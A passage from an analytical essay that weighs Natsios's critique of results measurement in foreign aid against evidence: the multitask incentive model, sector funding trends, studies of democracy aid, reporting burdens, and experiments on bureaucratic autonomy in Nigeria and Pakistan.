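This result holds only if the agent will do a reasonable amount of work for a salary alone. That assumption seems fair for most people who choose a career in aid, but supporters of targets often reject it.

When the second task can be measured only poorly, the answer is less extreme. A large bonus on a noisy measure makes the agent's income depend on luck, and a cautious agent will want higher pay in return. The principal therefore keeps α₂ low, and then has to keep α₁ low to match. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on every other task that competes for the same time.

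They also advise employers to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks in another. In aid, one officer could run an immunisation programme with targets while a colleague on a fixed salary worked with the justice minister. Natsios's plan to use separate methods for his three kinds of aid is similar. But somebody still has to divide the budget between the two officers, and if Congress judges that person by countable results, they have the same incentive to favour work that is easy to count.

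They also show that when an employer cannot measure someone's main work, it can still protect that work by restricting what else the person may do, so rules substitute for incentives. This would help explain why an agency whose work is so hard to observe has so many rules. Natsios wants both fewer indicators and simpler rules, but in their model an agency that gives up indicators has a reason to keep more of its rules.

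### Splitting 100 hours

An invented example shows how much the distortion can cost. An aid officer has 100 hours to divide between countable work, such as running a vaccination drive, and institution building, such as helping the health ministry to run its own. If the officer spends *a* hours on the first and *b* on the second, the total value is

10√a + 20√b

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before it. Total value is highest when the last hour on each task adds the same amount. This happens with 20 hours of countable work and 80 of institution building, which gives a total value of about 224.

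Head office can see only the countable work, and gives the officer extra credit worth three times that work's value. The officer still cares about the work itself, but now acts as if the formula were 40√a + 20√b, and so puts 80 into countable work and 20 into the rest. Reported output doubles, but total value falls by a fifth.

Now swap the weights, so that the countable work is the more valuable of the two, and keep the same rule for extra credit.

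| Value of the work | Extra credit? | Hours: countable work, institution building | Value of countable work | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10√a + 20√b | No | 20, 80 | 45 | 224 |
| 10√a + 20√b | Yes | 80, 20 | 89 | 179 |
| 20√a + 10√b | No | 80, 20 | 179 | 224 |
| 20√a + 10√b | Yes | 98.5, 1.5 | 198 | 211 |

With the weights swapped, institution building almost disappears, but the loss is only about 6 per cent. So evidence that hard-to-count work has shrunk does not by itself show that measurement did much harm. The harm also depends on what the lost work was worth, and people in aid disagree about this. Natsios would put most aid in the top half of the table, while someone who agrees with Easterly that donors should stick to particular tasks would choose the bottom half.

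The example also holds the officer's hours fixed, which understates the case for targets. Supporters of test-score bonuses expected teachers to work harder, and an aid officer with targets may do so too. Suppose the officer would put in only 64 useful hours without targets. Split in the best way, those hours would be worth 179, the same as the 100 badly split hours with targets. If the officer would work fewer than 64 hours without targets, the targets are worth having despite the distortion. With the weights swapped, the threshold is 89 hours.

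Natsios describes USAID officers as short of time, so they may not have had much slack for targets to remove. Targets could remove more slack in a school system where teachers draw salaries and stay at home. The model doesn't show which of these an aid agency resembles more.

### Health, governance and scholarships

Natsios offers three sets of figures as evidence that the distortion was real. Health programmes run by USAID and the State Department grew from about 6 per cent of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 per cent in 2008. The rule of law and good governance received only 8 per cent in 2009, or 4 per cent without Afghanistan and Iraq. USAID awarded 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships, apparently per year, in the 1980s, but fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010.

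The rise in health spending is large, though the later share is slightly uncertain. Natsios appears to have taken that figure from a Congressional Research Service report (2007) published five weeks into the 2008 budget year, so it must be a plan or an estimate. The timing of the rise fits his argument, since USAID was adding indicators throughout this period.

It also fits the history of AIDS. Effective drug combinations arrived only in the mid-1990s, and by 2010, according to Natsios, American aid was paying for the treatment of some two and a half million people, mostly through PEPFAR. Any government that decided to treat AIDS abroad would have raised its health spending a great deal, with or without a logframe. Aid officers did not make this decision. *Global Health* (Salaam-Blyther 2008) describes how support for global health grew considerably in Congress, which appropriated about $15.2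 billion for USAID's health programmes from 2001 to 2008. USAID officers could not choose to spend malaria money on judges, so they lacked the freedom that Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent has to divide time between tasks.

Measurement may still have influenced Congress, because members like programmes they can defend to voters. But countability alone does not predict very well what they paid for. In a footnote, Natsios quotes the journalist Laurie Garrett, who listed deaths in childbirth, children's lung and gut infections, and diarrhoea as the biggest killers in most poor countries, and pointed out that "there is no dysentery lobby". A death from diarrhoea is as easy to count as a death from AIDS, so countability cannot explain why AIDS got more attention.

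Agriculture is an even better test. Harvests are easy to measure, and Natsios admires the claim in obituaries of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug that his work saved 300 million lives. If donors favoured work that is easy to count, agricultural aid should have prospered. Natsios says it has struggled, for plausible reasons unrelated to measurement: environmental groups dislike irrigation, fertiliser and genetically modified seed, and American farm lobbies oppose helping foreign farmers.

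Health aid may also have grown because it works. Spending figures would look the same whether a donor moved money into bed nets because trials had shown that they save lives or because nets are easy to count. The two motives are hard to separate, since researchers find out that something works by measuring it. Whitty and Dercon would call a donor who acted on the trials a success for evidence, while Natsios would probably see the same donor as a victim of obsessive measurement disorder.

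A more basic problem with the governance figure is that it covers a single year, while crowding out is a claim about change. The available figures on change show an increase. *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson, 2007) found from USAID's budget records that the agency's spending on democracy and governance grew from $128 million in 1990 to $817 million in 2003, after adjusting for inflation. This was an increase of 538 per cent, while USAID's total aid grew by 19 per cent. Democracy's share of the agency's money therefore grew more than fivefold over a period that included the 1993 results act and the new indicators.

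Other estimates of the share differ, probably because they divide by different totals. In *The Taming of Democracy Assistance*, the political scientist Sarah Bush calculates that democracy aid rose from 8 per cent of the US aid budget in 1990 to 16 per cent in 2009, twice the share Natsios gives for that year. The wars account for some of the growth. Iraq alone received 31 per cent of US democracy assistance in 2004, according to Vanderbilt University's *U.S. assistance for democracy building still working* (2007), so Natsios is right to give a figure that excludes it. The end of the Cold War also created many new democracies to support. Governance aid might have grown faster still if it had been easier to count, but this is a much weaker claim than Natsios's, and a single year's share cannot support it.

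The fall in scholarships is the most striking of the three and the hardest to check, because Natsios gives no source for the numbers. He says that scholarships were the most successful thing USAID did, according to its officers and its own evaluations, and he blames the decline on demands for more controls, oversight and measurement of outcomes. But scholarships are as easy to count as bed nets, and "17,000 officials trained" would look good in any annual report. If measurement caused the decline, it must have been through the demand for outcomes, because a junior official with an American degree may take twenty years to become a minister. Counting only outputs, though cruder, might have done the programme less harm.

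The decline has other possible causes. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had less reason to compete for the loyalty of foreign students, and USAID lost many staff in the 1990s.

### What other donors fund

Natsios suspected that health had become the favourite sector of most European and Canadian donors too. More recent figures for all donors together do not show aid for health pushing out aid for government. In 2023 donors committed $34.9 billion to government and civil society, about 20 per cent more than in 2020, and $18.7 billion to health, according to DevelopmentAid's *Which economic sector receives the most aid?*

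This comparison makes aid for governance look larger relative to health aid than it is. The OECD, which collects the data, records most HIV programmes separately from health, under population and reproductive health. Devex's *Which sectors received the most aid in 2022* also warns that "government and civil society" is a broad category that includes funding for public administration. Such funding may help a friendly government pay its civil servants without necessarily building an institution.

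Health aid has not kept growing either. ONE's *Health ODA hits 10 year low* reports that emergency money for COVID-19 hid a downward trend, and that without it many large donors were spending less on health than before the pandemic. Health is still the easiest sector to measure, so something else must explain the decline. Sector shares after 2024 are almost useless for testing whether measurement pushes out other work, because total aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025 and five large economies accounted for nearly 96 per cent of the cut, according to Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts*.

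Totals for whole sectors are a crude measure in any case, because a health budget can pay for a foreign charity to vaccinate children or for a ministry to learn to do it. Natsios says that the second kind of work is losing out within health as well. Figures on that would test his claim much better than the growth of health spending as a whole, but he gives none.

### Tamer democracy aid

*Confront or Conform?* (Bush 2013) looks within one sector, democracy aid, and classifies more than 10,000 projects that the National Endowment for Democracy had funded since 1985. The Endowment is a semi-private foundation that distributes US government money. Most observers consider it the boldest American democracy donor and the least interested in measurement, so if measurement changed the Endowment, it probably changed other American democracy donors more.

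Bush counted a project as measurable if it could affect the country's politics or institutions in a way that can be measured on a numerical scale, and as confrontational if the government might see it as a threat to its immediate survival. She calls a project "tame" if it is measurable and not confrontational. Support for better local administration is tame, because the World Bank and others publish governance scores and the work threatens nobody. Support for a free press is confrontational. The share of measurable projects rose from about 20 per cent in the 1980s to more than half, while the share of confrontational ones fell from about 80 per cent to less than half.

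Her explanation centres on the NGOs that carry out the projects. They want to spread democracy, but to survive they also need money from donors and permission to work in the country. Donors cannot easily watch what an NGO does in Jordan, so they ask for numbers, such as how many women sit in parliament. Rulers let an NGO in if it causes them no trouble. Competition among NGOs increased both pressures. In 1985 as much as 90 per cent of the Endowment's grants went to large NGOs that worked in many countries, but by 2009 so many smaller and local groups were applying that their share had fallen to around 50 per cent. The results can suit dictators, who adopt quotas for women in parliament partly to look democratic.

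This is the best evidence that aid in a politically sensitive field moved towards countable and comfortable work. But it supports Eyben much more than Natsios, because work that challenges people in power declined and the growth was largely in governance, which Natsios counts as institution building and considers underfunded. Other sources show the same shift in US democracy aid generally. Seligson (2008), in *Trends in Democracy Assistance*, describes its expansion into "good governance", mainly decentralisation and the fight against corruption, which had received little attention in the early 1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy Promotion*, governance, the rule of law and human rights have typically received more money than elections and political competition.

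Bush also defines "measurable" very differently from Natsios. She counts a project as measurable if a numerical score exists for the aspect of a country it addresses, whether or not anyone asked the grantee for an indicator. She classes work on constitutions as measurable, while Natsios uses the Afghan constitution as his prime example of work that nobody could quantify. The rising share of measurable projects therefore shows that the Endowment changed what it funded, but not that demands for numbers caused the change.

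Several specialists questioned Bush's argument in a 2016 roundtable on her book, which Carothers (2016) introduced. Richard Youngs could not see why a push for measurable outcomes should make projects tame, since a donor could count the protests it had supported. Bush's own categories support his point, because she classes elections and human rights as both measurable and confrontational. By her account, NGOs avoid confrontation mainly because they need access, and they would still need it if donors stopped asking for numbers. Larry Garber of USAID objected that host governments now welcome much election aid, so it should not all count as confrontational. Bush suggests that organisations are already free to design programmes, but Garber said many of them long for that freedom. Youngs similarly said that many NGOs complain about the focus on measurable outcomes and see it as imposed by donors.

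Bush says her evidence shows that tame aid has helped some authoritarian governments to survive, but cannot show that it holds back democracy on average. She also accepts that changes in world politics explain part of the trend.

Her first recommendation, which might surprise readers of Natsios, is that donors should fund organisations that are easier to monitor, with fewer intermediaries between the donor and the work, because NGOs drift most from their goals when nobody can see what they are doing. She also recommends grants of five years instead of one or two, and more qualitative judgement of what grantees achieve. So the remedy for bad measurement might be closer contact with grantees, which costs more than having them fill in forms or leaving them alone.

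### Can anyone measure what democracy aid achieves?

Natsios's central principle is that the most transformational programmes are the least measurable. Yet he defends democracy aid, one of his main examples, with a statistical study of its effects. If researchers could show that it works, its effects were measurable, though perhaps slow to measure, which is how Natsios himself interprets the study.

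USAID commissioned the study of democracy aid in 2005, while Natsios was running the agency. He writes that it covered 1985 to 2005, but the version that Finkel and colleagues published in 2007 covers 165 countries from 1990 to 2003. They used 38,822 USAID budget records to separate democracy aid from the agency's other aid. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether foreign aid as a whole promotes democracy, though it is not obvious why aid for wells or vaccines would.

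The researchers measured results with two standard democracy scores. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates each country's political rights and civil liberties, which the researchers combined into a scale from 1 to 13. The Polity index runs from −10 to +10. Many countries were becoming more democratic in the 1990s anyway, so the researchers estimated a separate starting level and trend for each country and asked whether it did better than its own trend when it received more democracy aid. They also allowed for factors including economic growth, civil conflict, democracy in neighbouring countries and aid from other donors.

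They found that an extra $10 million in a year raised a country's Freedom House score by about a quarter of a point and its Polity score by just under half a point. No other kind of American or foreign aid had a clear effect. Without the extra money, the average country's Freedom House score was rising by only 0.04 points a year.

USAID may have sent money to countries that were about to improve, which would make its aid look more effective than it was. Its records don't show a consistent pattern of this kind. Egypt consistently received $30 million to $50 million despite a rating of about 3, while USAID wound down its work in successful countries such as Poland and Costa Rica. The researchers also tried to correct for the problem statistically, using factors that would influence how much aid a country received but would not directly affect its democracy. One was how often the *New York Times*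 mentioned the US secretary of state in connection with that country. The estimated effect of aid shrank only slightly. This measure is questionable because a country that preoccupies the secretary of state is likely to get diplomatic pressure as well as aid, and in 2003 the country with the most mentions was Iraq. But the estimate also stayed positive under several other methods.

Natsios emphasised the delay, taking the study to mean that democracy programmes often show results years after their funding has ended, so measuring them while they are running may not be much use. When the first results came out, one of the researchers did speak of effects "some two to three years in the future" (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt research finds U.S. assistance for democracy building works*, 2005). The 2007 article supports a more modest reading. More than half of the effect appeared without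 any lag, in a measure that averages two years of spending. The rest appeared one period later, and the researchers found nothing significant after that. They also tracked spending but not when programmes closed, so they could not say what happened after a programme ended.

A USAID mission could not have measured this effect for itself, less because of delay than because the effect in any one country was so small. The average country received only $2.3 million a year in democracy aid. At the estimated rate, that would raise its Freedom House score by about 0.06 points, but scores change only in whole points. The effect shows up only in a comparison of 165 countries over fourteen years. A mission director asked for the result of one year's democracy budget would have had nothing to report, even if the money had worked as the study suggests.

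Researchers can measure the average effect of democracy aid, but the manager of a single programme usually cannot measure that programme's effect. This is a good argument against setting annual targets for such programmes, but not against research. The National Academy of Sciences panel that reviewed USAID's evaluations of democracy programmes recommended a major investment in better evaluations. In the roundtable that Carothers introduced, Garber, who sat on the panel, agreed with most of this but doubted that democracy projects could be tested with the kind of experiments common in other fields.

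Some of the more detailed results show why these measures need careful interpretation. Aid for elections was associated with better elections, and aid for civil society with better conditions for it. But each extra million dollars for human rights was associated with a fall of about three-quarters of a point on a 100-point index of respect for those rights. Governments may have cracked down in response to the pressure, or the aid may have strengthened local groups, which then reported more of the existing abuses. In the second case, the index would have fallen because the programme was working, just as the average length of a court's cases rises when judges start clearing the backlog.

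The headline result is much weaker for later years. *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2018), written for USAID by much of the same team, repeated the analysis with newer data on 145 countries and a more detailed democracy index that runs from 0 to 100. An extra $10 million was associated with a gain of about 7 points from 1992 to 2000, but only about a third of a point from 2001 to 2014. The two periods rely partly on different spending records, which may account for some of the gap, and none of the team's corrections for reverse causation passed every statistical test. Still, a later paper by Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014*, also concludes that the effect "decreased dramatically". When Natsios claimed in 2010 that governance programmes produce results, most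 of the evidence came from the years when the estimated effect was larger.

The team did not test whether the indicators that multiplied after 2001 caused the decline, as a critic of measurement might suspect, and its other findings suggest different reasons. Democracy aid had less effect where the United States was also giving a lot of security assistance, where democracy was already weakening, and where large sums had gone before. The effect approached zero once a country was receiving $200 million to $300 million a year. Iraq and Afghanistan fit these conditions fairly well.

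The 2018 report does support the critics on two points. Aid had weaker and less certain effects when the amount varied sharply from year to year, and stronger effects when USAID concentrated it in one or two areas. Both findings favour the long-term, specialised programmes that Natsios wants. But other findings count against the view that tame aid is useless. Money for good governance was associated with improvements in governance, political competition, civil society and the media. Money for political competition had no such benefits, and its effects were negative in some of the models.

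This evidence doesn't quite cover the court project. In 2007 the researchers had no comparable data on the rule of law apart from human rights violations, and the only index of government effectiveness they could use covered four of their fourteen years. By 2018 they could draw on Varieties of Democracy, a very large database of political indicators. USAID gave them a list of what its rule-of-law money was supposed to improve, and they looked for indicators for each item. They found eight for checks and balances but none for "justice systems and institutions," so their rule-of-law index left out the area in which the court project works.

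## What reporting demands do to staff, planning and learning

Measurement can damage an aid project even if it diverts no funding. The court project could keep its full $20 million and still suffer if its staff wrote the plan mainly to satisfy the donor and then spent five years producing figures to match it. Critics of the results agenda often say that this happens, and that results frameworks have turned planning into paperwork.

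Critics say that reporting demands take up staff time, produce reports that no longer describe the work, and leave the agency learning less. These effects don't always occur together. A manager who rushes the annual report saves time but makes the report less accurate. One who carefully records every setback gives the agency plenty to learn from but has less time for the project itself.

### How much time goes on reporting

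The best-known figure comes from Ken Schofield, a former USAID mission director, who told Natsios in an email that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of a mission's year.

| Part of the year | What the mission was doing | Length, according to Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| October and November | Reviewing past performance and reporting on it | Two months |
| December to April | Writing the budget request to Congress, a strategic plan for the future and an operational plan for the current year | Four months |
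| August and September | Preparing and signing contracts and grants, once the year's money had arrived | Two months |

This description is rough, since December to April is five months and a task can dominate a month without filling it. More importantly, only the October and November work is clearly results reporting. If USAID had abolished every indicator, the mission would have saved up to a sixth of its year, and perhaps some of its planning time, but it would still have had to ask Congress for money and sign contracts. Natsios says separately that PART, the budget office's questionnaire, took two months of field staff's work each year, but these may be the same two months.

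Schofield's other estimate, that at least a third of USAID's officers had compliance jobs, has a similar problem. He based it on the specialties of career staff and left out USAID's many local employees. Compliance staff here include accountants, lawyers, auditors and procurement officers, and any agency that spends billions of dollars of public money needs a lot of them. Natsios doesn't give the share in an earlier decade or in another country's aid agency, which would help show whether a third was too many.

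Staff were also complaining well before the results agenda. In 1988 and 1989 Nena Vreeland, a USAID officer, asked colleagues in the Africa bureau who had just returned from the field how much of their time had gone on legal requirements, financial accountability and problems with contractors, and how much on substantive work such as site visits. She recalled in an interview, which Natsios quotes, that routine requirements had taken almost 100 per cent. Her inquiry was informal, and she was describing it about ten years later. But if paperwork and contractors already took up nearly all of staff's time in 1989, the results act of 1993 can't have been the cause.

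Planning already had problems before the results frameworks that are blamed for ruining it, and the reformers of the 1990s were trying to cut some of this work. Phyllis Dichter-Forbes, who led the reform at USAID, found that it took up to 27 months to get from a new idea to someone working on it in the field. Staff had more than 46 agency-wide manuals to follow, and none took precedence over the others. When her team drew a chart of the whole process, it stretched all the way round a State Department conference room and into the hallway. By the time a programme started, conditions in the country had often changed completely.

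PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, provides better evidence because staff there complained specifically about results data. Field staff told Natsios that they spent almost all their time filling in forms, adding up figures and sending reports to Washington, and had no time left to visit clinics or talk to local health leaders. This is still hearsay, and people may overestimate the hours they spend on work they resent.

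An agency could fairly easily get a better estimate of the staff time that results measurement takes by asking a random sample of employees to keep a diary for a few weeks, and repeating the exercise after changing the rules. The World Bank Group's *Results* (2013) was a simpler attempt, a five-minute questionnaire for employees in June 2013. But it also asked whether they would be interested in a "community of practice" on the subject. Employees interested in such a group probably spend more time on results measurement than most of their colleagues, so the answers would tend to exaggerate the average. Natsios lists how much staff time and public money to spend on results among the questions that few people had studied.

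### Complying on paper

Staff do not have to let a reporting system change what they do. Wilson, whose scheme of four kinds of agency Natsios borrowed, described how people at the bottom of an organisation respond when managers insist on numbers. Some supply them. Others ignore the activities that managers measure, and risk not being promoted. A third group produces enough statistics to keep managers happy and carries on with its own idea of good work. Organisational sociologists call the third response decoupling, because it separates what an organisation does from what it writes down. Eyben did this when she invented a number for her logframe.

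Decoupling reduces the distortion described by the multitask model, because staff who do not take a figure seriously will not neglect other work to improve it. But it leaves readers of the report with a less reliable guide to what staff are doing.

Suppose two teams are each training 200 of the 400 judges in the court project. The first team decides after a few months that the courses are not much use, so it runs them as quickly as it can and spends most of its time helping chief judges clear their backlogs. The second team also runs the courses quickly, but then does very little. Both report 200 trained judges, so the head office cannot tell them apart. This kind of reporting leaves the first team free to use its judgement, but it also hides the second team's idleness.

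Whether decoupling does more good than harm therefore depends on how good the staff's judgement is and whether someone can check it in another way. Wilson had some hope for staff judgement. He argued that people with advanced training and shared professional standards will resist perverse rules. Natsios saw this at USAID, where officers needed a graduate degree in a field such as public health or economics, but he thinks the resistance weakened as accountants and lawyers rose to senior posts. Professional standards also help only if the profession is right. USAID's agricultural advisers in Asia presumably met those standards, but farmers had no use for the advisers, and the agency discovered this only because evaluators asked.

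The Vietnam War is the worst case in Natsios's essay. Colin Powell recalled the figures for secure hamlets, the sweeps through the countryside and the body counts, "all of which we knew was nonsense, even as we did it". The officers had the better judgement that decoupling requires, and McNamara could have learned more from an honest conversation with Powell than from his indices. But the officers kept their judgement to themselves, and the false figures went up the chain of command.

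A report can also misrepresent the work unintentionally. PEPFAR counted each person who came to a clinic to get AIDS drugs. The total may have been accurate as a count of first visits, but it overstated how many people were on treatment because many never came back. After critics complained that PEPFAR did little for local institutions, it said that 32 per cent of its budget had gone on training. Natsios calls this misleading at best. The trainees had been hired away from existing hospitals and clinics to give out the drugs, which may have weakened those institutions.

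Roche, summarising the cases in the Big Push Forward's book, says that staff who successfully adapted or resisted reporting rules also needed safe places to discuss what was working and what was not. This seems right, though the condition is hard to meet. An agency that tolerates formulaic reports needs another way for staff to report bad news, and they will use it only if they trust the people they are telling.

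### The Big Push Forward's survey

The movement tried to find out how common these experiences were. It invited people working in aid to answer a survey about their dealings with the results agenda, and about 150 did. Brendan Whitty, one of the movement's conveners, wrote up the findings.

The respondents were less hostile to the tools than one might expect. Some said the tools had improved the design of their programmes, or helped them learn and account for their work. *Obsessive Measurement Disorder or Pragmatic Bureaucracy?* (Alexius and Vähämäki, 2024) cites Whitty's study among the research in which people saw measurement as good for monitoring, evaluation and learning. The academics and consultants gave the most negative answers. They have the advantage of seeing many programmes, but they are less likely than a programme manager to have used a logframe to run one.

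The movement deserves credit for publishing results that complicated its own case. But the survey can't establish which experience is typical, because the respondents selected themselves. Suppose that, of 1,000 aid workers, 200 are unhappy with their reporting duties and 800 are content. If half of the unhappy workers answer a survey, but only one in sixteen of the others, two-thirds of the 150 replies will be complaints. The bias could also go the other way, if people who were afraid to speak at the movement's conference avoided its survey too.

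Asking a defined group of people, and then chasing the replies, largely avoids this. DFID (2013) did so in the same period for a survey of how its staff used evidence. It invited 552 people and 446 (81 per cent) took part. If 80 per cent of those who replied had held some opinion, nearly two-thirds of everyone invited would have held it, even if all 106 who did not reply disagreed. Staff may have given polite answers because their employer was asking. The questions were also about whether people valued research, had the skills to use it and got support from their managers, so the survey did not measure how they felt about logframes. But it shows that the ministry could have asked a representative sample about the results agenda in the same year that Eyben and Roche were urging it to study the effects of its own rules.

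### What annual reviews are for

The most authoritative criticism of the British aid system came from its own watchdog, ICAI. Its 2015 review of how DFID tried to achieve lasting impact drew on earlier ICAI reports and other research. Roche quotes the review at length. He chose passages that suited a book he was about to publish on the same theme, but they include some praise.

ICAI found that the results agenda had achieved two of its main aims, making DFID more disciplined about measurement and more accountable for British aid. But it also complained that DFID's tools, including its overall results framework, favoured quantity over quality. The framework showed how much DFID was doing but not how much difference this made to people's lives. ICAI worried that partners would conclude that DFID cared more about the number of beneficiaries than about lasting change. Many partners told ICAI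 that DFID had promoted better results management so single-mindedly that it had neglected to lead the thinking about long-term development.

ICAI regarded a programme's design as a best guess at how to solve a complicated problem, which staff should revise as they learn more. The annual review was the obvious time to do this, but reviews concentrated far more on whether the contractor was delivering efficiently than on how to achieve a lasting effect.

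In the court project, a reviewer of the kind ICAI describes would arrive after two years, find that 210 judges had passed the test against a target of 200, and give the project a good mark. A reviewer who wanted to learn something would ask why half the clerks were still keeping records on paper. The contractor knows the answer but has little reason to tell the person marking the project, which makes it hard to combine marking and learning in one meeting.

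ICAI also noted that the average DFID programme lasted three years, so real change would often take several programmes in a row. It wanted programmes to build up the right policies and institutions step by step. It said DFID did this well in many cases, but that DFID's procedures for managing results did not necessarily encourage it. Good staff were therefore working this way despite a system that gave them little help, much as Wilson would have predicted. But ICAI, whose job was to check on an aid agency, was asking for less emphasis on quick, countable results, which Natsios's theory would not have predicted.

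USAID had lost learning more directly when it closed its evaluation centre. The new standard indicators were supposed to replace the centre, but they could not explain why a programme was failing. Using indicators did not require closing the centre, since USAID had both before its budget cuts.

### Four results reforms in Sweden

Sweden's experience suggests that the demand for results is older than the results agenda and very hard to satisfy. Janet Vähämäki, a researcher at the Stockholm Environment Institute, traced this demand in a 2017 thesis on Sida, the Swedish aid agency. She and Susanna Alexius write in a later book that new results initiatives began in 1971, 1981, 1998 and 2012. Each was meant to reduce uncertainty by demonstrating that aid works. They describe this as a reform every decade, although the second and third initiatives were 17 years apart.

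There would have been less need for later reforms if earlier ones had given politicians the certainty they wanted. It may be that nobody can provide such certainty about work as unpredictable as aid, so each system disappoints and a new government or director starts again. Or the reforms may have been modestly useful, but each generation of politicians wanted its own. The dates alone fit both explanations. They do count against the idea that obsessive measurement began in the United States and spread to Europe, because Sida started its reforms at about the time USAID was introducing the logframe.

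After 2016, "trust-based management" became fashionable in Swedish government, and most aid organisations were eager at least to talk about it. In some places, "learning", "adaptive" or "agile" replaced the word "results". Alexius and Vähämäki are also wary of this new approach and mention that it has its own critics.

### Pragmatic bureaucrats

Their 2024 book starts from Natsios's phrase and examines how common the disorder is. They interviewed about 80 people and analysed hundreds of documents from aid projects that Swedish taxpayers at least partly funded. The interviewees worked for public agencies, companies, charities and universities, so the book traces reporting demands from one organisation to the next, which studies of a single agency cannot do.

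Alexius, who works at the Stockholm Centre for Organizational Research, and Vähämäki say they were pleasantly surprised to find more pragmatic bureaucracy than obsessive measurement disorder. They define pragmatic bureaucracy as using judgement to find a "sweet spot" where bureaucracy is "used rationally when possible, and pragmatically when needed". The officials they describe were trying to avoid both too much control, which leads to Natsios's disorder, and too little, which allows corruption and jobs for friends. Most followed the rules where they made sense and found more creative ways of complying where they did not.

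The book also describes how controls do harm. Projects often have to report before their results have had time to appear, so staff use approximations. These are meant to make a complicated project easy to understand, but they often raise new questions, which lead to requests for more numbers. Arguments over what should count as a result create more paperwork. Planning and measurement tend to be most intense where uncertainty is greatest, which is also where the figures are likely to be least reliable.

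Reporting demands also multiply down the aid chain. Most of the organisations in the study were both donors and recipients, so they were audited by one partner while auditing another. An organisation that feels closely controlled may respond by controlling others more closely. If the court project's donor asks its contractor for quarterly figures, the contractor may ask the local training college for monthly ones, to be safe. A minister who adds one indicator is unlikely to see the extra work it creates at the college.

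Yet most of the officials thought the results process was important. They valued it more for making their work look legitimate and keeping up hope that aid could achieve something than as proof that it had. One can sympathize, since aid needs public support, but this is also rather worrying, because taxpayers who read the reports probably take them as proof.

The finding that pragmatism is more common than obsessive measurement disorder deserves some caution, because it comes mainly from officials describing their own conduct, and few people would tell a researcher that they measure obsessively. Pragmatic bureaucracy is also defined as using judgement to find the right balance, so an official who bent a rule and caused a disaster would presumably not count as pragmatic. A study of when bending the rules works would have to identify the officials who do it first, and then see how their projects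 turned out.

### Autonomy and monitoring in Nigeria

Two studies of civil servants outside the aid agencies come much closer to this. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied some 4,700 public projects in Nigeria. They hand-coded independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project was complete, so an organisation could not improve its score by writing a better report.

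They then surveyed how the organisations responsible for the projects managed their staff, adapting a method that the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had developed for private firms. Two groups of management practices mattered most. One was autonomy, roughly how much say staff have in carrying out a policy and how freely they can adapt it to a particular project. The other was incentives and monitoring, such as tracking and rewarding staff performance.

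Organisations that gave their staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In an earlier version of the paper, an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy (a sizeable but not extreme difference between organisations) went with completion rates about 18 per cent higher, and the same increase in incentives and monitoring went with rates about 14 per cent lower. Rasul and Rogger attribute the negative effect partly to badly aimed incentives for civil servants who have several tasks, which is another case of the multitask problem.

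Monitoring should work best on projects like these, because an engineer can check whether a well exists. If it did badly even there, there is little reason for optimism about using it on an adviser's conversations with a justice minister. But nobody assigned the management practices at random. A ministry whose projects keep failing may start to monitor its staff more closely, and a ministry with capable staff can leave them alone. Either would produce the same pattern even if monitoring did no harm.

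Completion is also only an output, since a finished well may be dry or in the wrong village. The study itself relied on extensive measurement by outsiders. It is evidence against certain ways of managing people, but it gives no reason to stop inspecting wells.

### An experiment with buyers in Pakistan

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment to establish cause and effect. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 officials in 26 districts who buy supplies for public offices. These officials normally needed government accountants to approve their purchases, and the accountants could ask for more documents or delay approval.

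The researchers randomly divided the officials into four groups. The first group got more autonomy. They could make more purchases without prior approval, and there were limits on the paperwork the accountants could demand. The second group could earn bonuses for getting good value for money, the third got both changes, and the fourth carried on as before. The researchers compared the prices that officials paid for standard goods such as paper, adjusting for differences in quality.

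Autonomy on its own cut prices by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality, while the bonuses had little effect overall. Both results depended on how promptly the accountants gave approval. Autonomy saved most where they had tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, perhaps because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. Where the accountants were prompt, autonomy helped much less, but the bonuses did work. The officials' time records fit this pattern. Those with more autonomy spent more time on purchasing, but this lowered prices only where the accountants had been causing delays.

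This is good evidence for one of Natsios's complaints, that the people who guard public money can waste it. It does not show that less control is generally better, because the right remedy depended on who was causing the delay. A bonus is not much use to an official who is waiting for someone else to act on an order. The same would apply to an aid officer who has a target for trained judges but has to wait a year for a contract.

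The experiment applies most directly to procurement. USAID also buys computers, and the long waits that Dichter-Forbes found suggest it could have made savings. The experiment applies less well to advice or institution building, where there is no standard price and an official who misuses new freedom is much harder to catch. Neither the Nigerian nor the Pakistani study tested a logframe, an annual review or any other report to a foreign donor.

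The closest evidence from aid itself is Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), which compared ratings of more than 14,000 projects from nine donors and included eight case studies. Honig found that giving field staff more discretion helped most in unpredictable countries and on work that is hard to measure, while tighter control from headquarters could suit simpler tasks.

An aid agency could copy the Punjab experiment fairly cheaply. It could choose half of its country offices at random and free them from most annual indicators for five years, while keeping financial audits everywhere. Staff in both halves would keep time diaries, and outside evaluators would visit a sample of projects without relying on the offices' own reports. The hard part would be agreeing beforehand on what the evaluators should look for in a project like the courts, because if the agency had a good answer, it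 could have put it in the logframe.

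## Do countable results last, and do they protect aid budgets?

In 2010 Natsios predicted that two closely measured American health programmes, PEPFAR and the President's Malaria Initiative, would collapse if Washington cut their funding, because they had built few local institutions. Supporters of the results agenda hoped that good figures would maintain taxpayers' and politicians' support for aid, which might prevent such cuts. In 2025 the US government froze its foreign aid and then closed USAID, which partly tests both views.

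### An assembly line for AIDS treatment

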